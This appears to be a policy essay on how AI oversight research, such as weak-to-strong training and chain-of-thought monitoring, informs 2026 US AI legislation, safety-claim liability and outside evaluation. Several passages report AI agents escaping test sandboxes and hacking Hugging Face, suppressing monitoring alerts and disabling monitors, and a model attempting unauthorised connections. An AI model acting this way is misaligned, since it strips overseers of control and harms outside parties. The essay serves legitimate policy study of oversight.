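Rewarding confidence raised the typical result on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest model. But no method worked on every task. Using a chain of models helped with chess, but it made little difference to the language tests and none to reward modelling.

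A company could present these results to a committee as progress, since a simple change tripled the gap recovered in the hardest version of the language tests and Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging". A critic could reply that plain training did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They described their methods as proofs of concept, not "practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

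Even the best figure supports both descriptions. In the earlier example, recovering 80% of the gap would bring the large model to 84% accuracy. In 1,000 cases it would make 160 mistakes, compared with 400 by its supervisor and 100 if it had learned from correct answers. The company could truthfully tell the committee that the large model made 60% fewer mistakes than its supervisor, and the critic could add that, because of poor supervision, it made 60% more than it would have with correct answers.

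The formula requires correct answers, a more basic problem that neither description addresses. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody will have these for tasks that people cannot evaluate. On reward modelling, a large model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the mistakes of a much weaker supervisor. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers. A law couldn't sensibly set a minimum for the gap recovered, because no one could measure it on the tasks where it matters most.

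The experiments may also have been too easy. The models were trained on human writing, which included human-level work on these tasks, but a superhuman model will not have been trained on superhuman work in the same way. A superhuman model may also imitate people's mistakes more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, finds that the main limits on success come from the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the strong model must not train on the weak model's labels for too long. On some tasks, and under certain assumptions, the strong model provably beats the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. Human judges of alignment research would not meet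 the calibration requirement if Bowkis and colleagues are right that their judgement is systematically wrong in some ways, since they would then be confident in some of their mistakes.

### How a demonstration can support a law

Companies often object that nobody knows how to comply with a proposed rule. A published method answers this objection only to the extent that it has been shown to work. Weak-to-strong training does not answer it, because its developers advised against using it yet. Chain-of-thought monitoring answers it much better. OpenAI monitors most of its advanced models' work, using an estimated 20% more computing power for the work it monitors, so a company that calls monitoring impractical has to explain why OpenAI can do it.

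The explanation might be good, because a smaller company may have less computing power to spare and Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A legislature that requires monitoring should therefore also require developers to keep testing whether their monitors work, so that the law does not keep mandating a method that has stopped working.

Failed experiments can also help the case for a law, by showing that current methods will not be good enough. The poor results on reward modelling are evidence of this kind. A law could prevent a developer from releasing a sufficiently capable system until the developer shows that it can supervise that system somehow. Because this rule would not require the failed method, it would answer opponents of regulation who ask why the law should require something that does not work. A failed experiment would then be a reason to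 delay the system's release rather than the law. Supporters should admit that the rule becomes a ban if no method ever works.

A further argument for a law is that, without one, cautious companies will adopt a new oversight method but reckless ones, which need it more, will not. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and a new method would reduce that to 1%. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 23% when nobody uses the method. If four developers use it, the chance falls to about 9%, and the fifth accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If all five use it, the chance falls to about 5%.

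This argument is strongest for methods that cost money or slow a product down. Companies that save on human raters by using AI feedback have a reason to adopt it whatever the law requires. Monitoring, by contrast, takes computing power that a company could otherwise use for research or customers. Requiring a method everywhere also makes sense only if the method works. If all five developers relied on the same faulty monitor, one kind of misbehaviour could go undetected at all of them.

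### How a demonstration can mislead lawmakers

After a successful experiment, legislators may be tempted to write the method into law too early. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with general principles, such as a duty to make advanced AI systems safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty about what is required, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. One of the paper's examples of a specific rule is a requirement to train models with human feedback. If Congress had passed that rule in 2023, developers would have had to use a method that OpenAI's researchers expected to work poorly on superhuman models.

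This argument is about the form of a law, and Schuett and colleagues do not use it to oppose regulation. They recommend that governments first make broad principles mandatory, along with some specific rules where these are already possible, and make the requirements more specific over time. They add two conditions, that regulators and other outsiders closely watch how companies comply and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. Without these, a duty to be "safe" would leave each company to decide what the word means, which is close to self-governance. Published experiments could help governments move from principles to rules later, especially if outsiders have repeated them.

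Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, for avoiding this problem. The bill sets one standard, that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and licenses competing organisations to verify that they meet it. These verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. Fathom developed this model, so its approval is unsurprising. Competition could favour lenient verifiers, which would make the power to revoke licences essential.

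Opponents of detailed mandates sometimes see more flexibility in a proposal than it offers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed role for NIST because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she wants the standards to be "enforceable" and no covered model to be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them.

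A good result can also lead lawmakers to trust the company that produced it. A lawmaker impressed by the weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023 might have decided to leave the supervision of superintelligent AI to OpenAI. Five months later, OpenAI disbanded the team that ran them. The results were still valid, but they were not evidence that OpenAI would keep funding the research.

The last worry is that companies will publish less if their results lead to legal duties. This seems doubtful for successful methods, because a company that already uses a method may be glad to see its rivals forced to pay for it too. The worry is more plausible for failures, because a company that reports how often its monitors miss misbehaviour gives regulators a reason for stricter rules and lawyers evidence to use against it. If companies responded by publishing only their successes, lawmakers would get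 too favourable an impression of the field.

Legislators could limit this damage by requiring companies to report certain tests whatever the outcome, but they cannot require experiments that nobody has thought of. Burns and colleagues devised a new way to study a problem and reported where their methods failed, which no reporting rule would have required. So even a well-designed law could still do some of this damage. Outsiders could check by counting how many failures developers publish before and after a law takes effect.

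### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

When a method is ready, lawmakers still have to decide who must use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses an economic model to show that the wrong choice can reduce safety. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue from the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

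A simple version shows how a rule backfires. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns each of the two companies 1, and that *x* units of safety work cost a company *x*². Without a rule, each company does half a unit, because further work would cost it more than it earned. The product's safety is then 1, and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 0.9, but binds only the specialist. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to do it all, at a cost of 0.81. That leaves the specialist a profit of 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.9 without doing any safety work, more than the 0.75 it made before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

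| Minimum safety level | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 for the specialist only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A stricter rule for the specialist alone does make the product safer, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist from quitting and takes nearly all the profit. Binding both companies works best, because each wants the other to do more and the law assures each that the other will. This version of the model assumes that the companies split revenue equally, whereas in the full model they bargain over the split. Laufer and colleagues found that the backfiring effect occurs under a wide range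 of conditions, as long as the developer would spend something on safety without a law and the specialist would make a profit.

The result applies only to weak laws that bind the specialists alone, though the paper's title could easily mislead a legislator into thinking that any weak safety law is worse than none. Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress concentrate on the developers of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' AI tools, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

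The model is still relevant to oversight research, because customers often can't apply the methods that developers publish. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot does not control how the developer trains it or what the developer monitors during internal tests. If the law held only the hospital responsible, the developer would have less reason to pay for those methods, even if they had worked well in its own experiments.

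### What members of Congress cited in 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would make AI developers responsible for taking reasonable precautions against harm. The main participants were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking such precautions and could send government auditors to test their products.

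The negotiators were still arguing over the text, so public statements are the only evidence of their reasons. Cruz named biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to test them with government experts. Neither mentioned an oversight experiment. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published four days earlier, linked the pressure on Congress to reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left leading companies.

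Other proposals followed a similar pattern. The table gives the reasons that sponsors stated, which may not be the ones that moved them.

| Date | Proposal or letter | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Rapid progress, catastrophic risk, avoiding a patchwork of state laws |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Preventing "catastrophic harm" |
| September | Senate duty of care (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Biological and nuclear threats, the greatest risks from AI models |
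| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Experts' warnings that people cannot control the technology |
| 7 October | Cantwell's framework | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, agents escaping from tests |
| 18 November | Letter to the White House (Cantwell, Rounds) | Recent security incidents and one company's test result |
| 19 November | SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Models breaking out of tests and hacking companies, experts' warnings |

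The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act made the clearest appeal to incidents. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and said that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. Two months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts showed that mandatory standards were needed, although they accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency.

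But incidents cannot explain every proposal. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft released on 4 June, several weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quoted the bill's sponsors on the speed of AI progress and the need for clear national rules. The November election also changed lawmakers' incentives. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

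A sponsor can also cite or respond to an incident without writing a bill that covers it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

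That attack is also hard to classify, because it began as an experiment but did real harm to another company. The letter from Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds is a clearer case of lawmakers citing a test. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they mentioned a finding by the Canadian AI company Cohere that a Chinese model, Qwen, had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during testing. This demonstration of failure came from a company that makes competing models, and it provides little evidence about whether any oversight method works.

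Sanders came closest to citing the state of oversight research. In early December he told the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world "say we cannot control" the technology, according to an Associated Press report published by the television station WPXI. Burns and colleagues had argued more narrowly that human feedback would probably not be enough to control superhuman models. In the same Associated Press report, Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The results from Astra support her claim for chain-of-thought monitoring.

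In July OpenAI had working monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. This shows that a rule requiring monitors would have been feasible and that a company could not be relied on to use them unless required to. It may be the best argument that oversight research offers these sponsors, but none of them used it in the statements that their offices and reporters published. Lehane came close to making this argument in September, when he asked Congress to make monitoring mandatory, but he was speaking for OpenAI.

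Opponents of new rules did not rely on oversight research either. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, and Reuters inferred that he would probably not sign a new law. If Congress fails to pass one, his opposition will be a far more likely reason than developers' published oversight research.

### From published results to required proof

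Several of the 2026 proposals would legally require developers to demonstrate safety. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, Cantwell wants an audit before release and tests of whether a system can change itself to get around human oversight. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reported that Representative Jayapal's framework would require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities. Someone other than the developer would then choose the test and see the failures.

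Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. It would require safety tests and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, and the expected harm would have to exceed either $1 billion in losses or 50 deaths and severe injuries. Poor results in an oversight experiment would not be enough to stop a release unless they pointed to a disaster on that scale. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

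The Senate's duty of care could give published research more weight. Reuters could not establish what would count as a "reasonable" precaution. If Congress leaves the word undefined, regulators and courts will need a standard of comparison. A method that one developer has tested, published and used at a known cost is an obvious candidate, and a company that did not use it would have to explain why. Chain-of-thought monitoring might qualify as such a method, but weak-to-strong training would not yet.

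## What makes a developer answerable for its safety claims?

A developer can already face a penalty for a false safety claim, but American law protects investors and consumers from such claims better than it protects legislators, the audience that matters most to the charge of safety-washing. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Audience | Rule | Maximum penalty | Main gap |
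|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Risks short of catastrophe |
| European Commission | EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Misleading statements that the Commission did not request |
| US federal officials | False-statements law | Five years in prison | Most letters to Congress about a bill |
| A court or committee, under oath | Federal perjury law | Five years in prison | Misleading answers that are literally true |
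| Consumers in California | Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Claims made only to officials |
| Investors | Securities Exchange Act | 20 years in prison, for wilful violations | Many forecasts |

SB 53 comes closest to covering what developers tell lawmakers about oversight. The AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law bars companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from such models or how they manage it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue, and only these larger companies can be fined.

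The ban applies to any audience, so its wording covers a letter to a legislator as well as a blog post, though a developer would probably reply that the US Constitution protects lobbying. The ban is much narrower in subject, because it concerns catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that monitoring stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would fall outside the ban.

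SB 53 also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A California Legislature analysis lists this exemption among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company could therefore escape a penalty for overstating an oversight method if its researchers had reasonable grounds for optimism. It would have a much weaker defence if its own tests had already contradicted the claim.

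European law sets a stricter standard for a narrower set of statements. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which has applied since August 2026, allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. A company could break the rule with a true but incomplete answer, such as one that leaves out which of its work it does not monitor. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate.

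### When a true statement misleads

The US law against false statements to federal officials covers Congress only in certain matters, such as a committee's investigation. It probably does not cover a company's letter about a pending bill. It might not cover Jason Kwon's reply to the five senators about OpenAI's computing power either, because the senators wrote to the company as individuals.

Witnesses who lie under oath can be prosecuted for perjury, but a careful witness can mislead a committee without committing perjury. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, and did not mention his own. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that this was not perjury and that the lawyer should have asked a further question. Similarly, if a legislator asks whether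 a company monitors its most dangerous tests, and the witness replies that the company has monitored its models for years, the legislator should ask again about the tests. Companies testified under oath at the New York hearing in October 2026, and how much the oath helped there also depended on how precise the questions were.

A company can mislead a committee with a true claim about its research. For example, it can say that AI-written critiques helped people find bugs in its experiments, and leave members to assume that its own reviewers use them. SB 53 and consumer law can cover misleading statements as well as false ones. The Attorney General would still have to show what a reasonable listener would have understood, and that the difference between that and the company's actual practice mattered.

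Forecasts are even harder to punish. When OpenAI set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years, nobody could have proved the statement false, so a prosecutor would have needed evidence that the company did not mean it, such as an internal plan with a different goal. American securities law also protects many forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, had reason to be more careful in their prospectuses than in their policy papers.

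One securities case closely resembles the charge that developers cite methods they do not use. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 between them to settle charges of making false claims about AI. Delphia had said that it applied machine learning to its clients' data when choosing investments, but according to the SEC it did not. The SEC can check such a claim fairly easily because its examiners can inspect an adviser's records. Outsiders usually have no such power to check an AI developer's claims about its internal monitoring.

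### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is testing whether general assurances about safety can break the law. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had robust monitoring and secure testing environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

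These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's approach. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply does not address whether the assurances were misleading, because a company can share a problem with its rivals and still misdescribe its own safeguards. OpenAI's better argument is that words like "robust" are vague. If a court treats them as opinion, developers will be answerable only for more specific claims.

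Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigation suggests that a state with a subpoena can learn things that a reader of company reports cannot, though the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness, so their number is a poor measure of the total danger. Bonta also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and mostly sent public information and redacted messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively.

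The fines might be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates, which could cost far more.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, partly under its consumer law on deceptive trade practices, and is seeking higher fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Consumer law fits that accusation because users choose a product partly on such assurances. It fits less well when a legislator weakens a bill after reading about an experiment.

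Both states sued over harm they say had already occurred. If a company exaggerates its oversight but has no serious incident, it may never have to defend the exaggeration.

### A framework written for the law

SB 53 bans misleading statements and also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers can be fined for not following their frameworks, which changes the legal standing of documents that companies used to write for themselves.

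OpenAI had described its voluntary Preparedness Framework to several governments, and in May 2026 it published a second document in response to the new laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of laws including California's, and summarises the safety framework that OpenAI uses under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

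If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken the framework SB 53 makes binding. A misleading statement about the promise could still violate the law's broader ban on misleading statements. A company has a good reason to keep two documents, because putting its most ambitious practices into the binding one would risk a fine for failing at something its rivals had never attempted. But officials who read both may not realise that the more ambitious one is harder to enforce.

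The new framework contains some firm commitments. OpenAI will not deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and it will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Other passages leave OpenAI more freedom. It "may solicit" advice from outside experts, and it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level by "holistic judgment". The framework's second tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring, but OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI does not state in the framework what share of its work it monitors or how much misbehaviour its monitors catch.

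A security claim can mislead readers and still be hard to call false. OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, its agents escaped from such an environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could reasonably say that the sandbox existed and the restrictions were real, but a reader in May would have trusted them too much.

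SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law mainly prevents companies from dropping promises without telling the public. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause development.

### Who checks, and what they see

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. When a large developer releases a model, it must report to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but it may report that none did. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

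Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for independent audits. California's AB 1405, one of the bills OpenAI endorsed, covers auditors through a state registry and rules on their independence. A registry does not require developers to hire an auditor, but it can make an audit requirement elsewhere more useful.

The most detailed checks are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack happened long before any release, and some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it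 is one of the organisations that now do this work, but the July attack supports its case.

The terms vary a great deal, as the table shows. It includes the Attorney General for comparison.

| Checker | Who chose it | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
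| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| California's Attorney General | The state's voters | What a subpoena obtains | Allegations and evidence in court |

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company hardware and office space. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. The resulting terms are much better than a veto, because METR can say when it thinks a redaction hides something important, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

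OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four organisations OpenAI chose but argued that access based on the needs of each evaluation falls short of what Altman had promised. A six-person team from Apollo, one of the four, will spend four months examining claims, including whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Goodfire, another of the four, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor.

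Business ties are another problem. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess. Yet its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic will pay directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on one contract, but a critical report could damage a partnership it wants to keep. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

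A voluntary evaluation can still have legal consequences. If METR told Anthropic that a monitor missed a type of attack, and Anthropic then told a committee that the monitor caught everything, Anthropic would struggle to defend its statement as reasonable. METR's report would provide the evidence needed for a case under SB 53. This legal risk could lead a less scrupulous company to avoid evaluators who are likely to find problems, which is a reason to make such evaluations compulsory.

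### Checking one claim

If a company tells a legislature, "We monitor all workloads that use tools," a committee would need to ask several more questions before relying on that statement.

The committee should first ask what the company counts as a workload, and which models and stages of development the word "all" includes. If a company ran 10,000 tool-using workloads in a month, of which 9,900 were routine coding and 100 were tests of hacking ability, it could leave out only the tests and report 99% coverage while monitoring none of its most dangerous work. The committee should also ask whether the monitor reads everything in a covered workload or only a sample.

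Coverage does not measure how often a monitor detects misbehaviour. Testers can measure this by planting known cases and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, its detection rate on that test is 90%. The figure is more convincing if the company's engineers did not know the cases in advance, and if the cases include a model that is trying to hide what it is doing.

An alert then has to lead to action. If staff respond in time to 80% of correct alerts, a monitor with a 90% detection rate stops only 72% of the misbehaviour in the workloads it covers. False alarms make responding well harder. Suppose one workload in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million workloads, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, and tired reviewers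 might start dismissing alerts.

The committee should also ask whether the models can interfere with the monitor. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A workload could then count as monitored when it started but run unmonitored afterwards.

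Every answer needs a date, because the company may have extended its monitoring only recently, as OpenAI did in 2026, and a new model may be harder to monitor than the last. It should also include who verified it, what they inspected and whether the company could edit their report. A company with good answers could, for example, tell the committee, "In November our monitors read every tool-using workload, including tests. They caught 90% of the cases that outside testers planted, and staff can pause any workload within 30 minutes."

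This version is far more useful to a legislator, but riskier for the company, because someone could prove each part of it wrong. The company's lawyers will usually prefer a vague statement such as "we have robust monitoring". A law requiring every large developer to report the same figures would remove the advantage of being vague.

### Objections

In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant worried that punishing misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That would be a real loss, since outsiders have learned much of what they know from candid interviews and research posts. The law limits the problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith and by requiring some disclosures. But it does not require companies to disclose unfavourable research results, so companies are most likely to withhold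 those.

Thorough checks are also expensive. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that such a small team would spend most of its effort keeping up with documents. He still preferred the arrangement to none. A small team can do useful work if it picks a few important claims and tests them without warning, but nobody should treat its silence on other subjects as approval. SB 53 spares small developers the cost by limiting the heaviest duties to companies with large revenues, though a small company could also train a dangerous model.

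Secrecy is harder to resolve, because some details of a monitor's weaknesses must stay private. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits and keep the full text for five years. An evaluator that can read the full text and publicly dispute redactions adds a check that the public cannot provide. Developers could usually publish detection rates on planted cases without describing the cases.

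Audits can also produce paperwork without making anything safer. An auditor who checks only whether OpenAI followed its framework could never fault it for failing to consult outside experts, because under the framework OpenAI "may" consult them but doesn't have to. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness. Auditors can avoid this problem by measuring results, such as how many planted cases a monitor catches, though a developer may then tune its monitor to the test. To prevent that, auditors would have to keep changing the cases and withhold them from the developer until the test was over.
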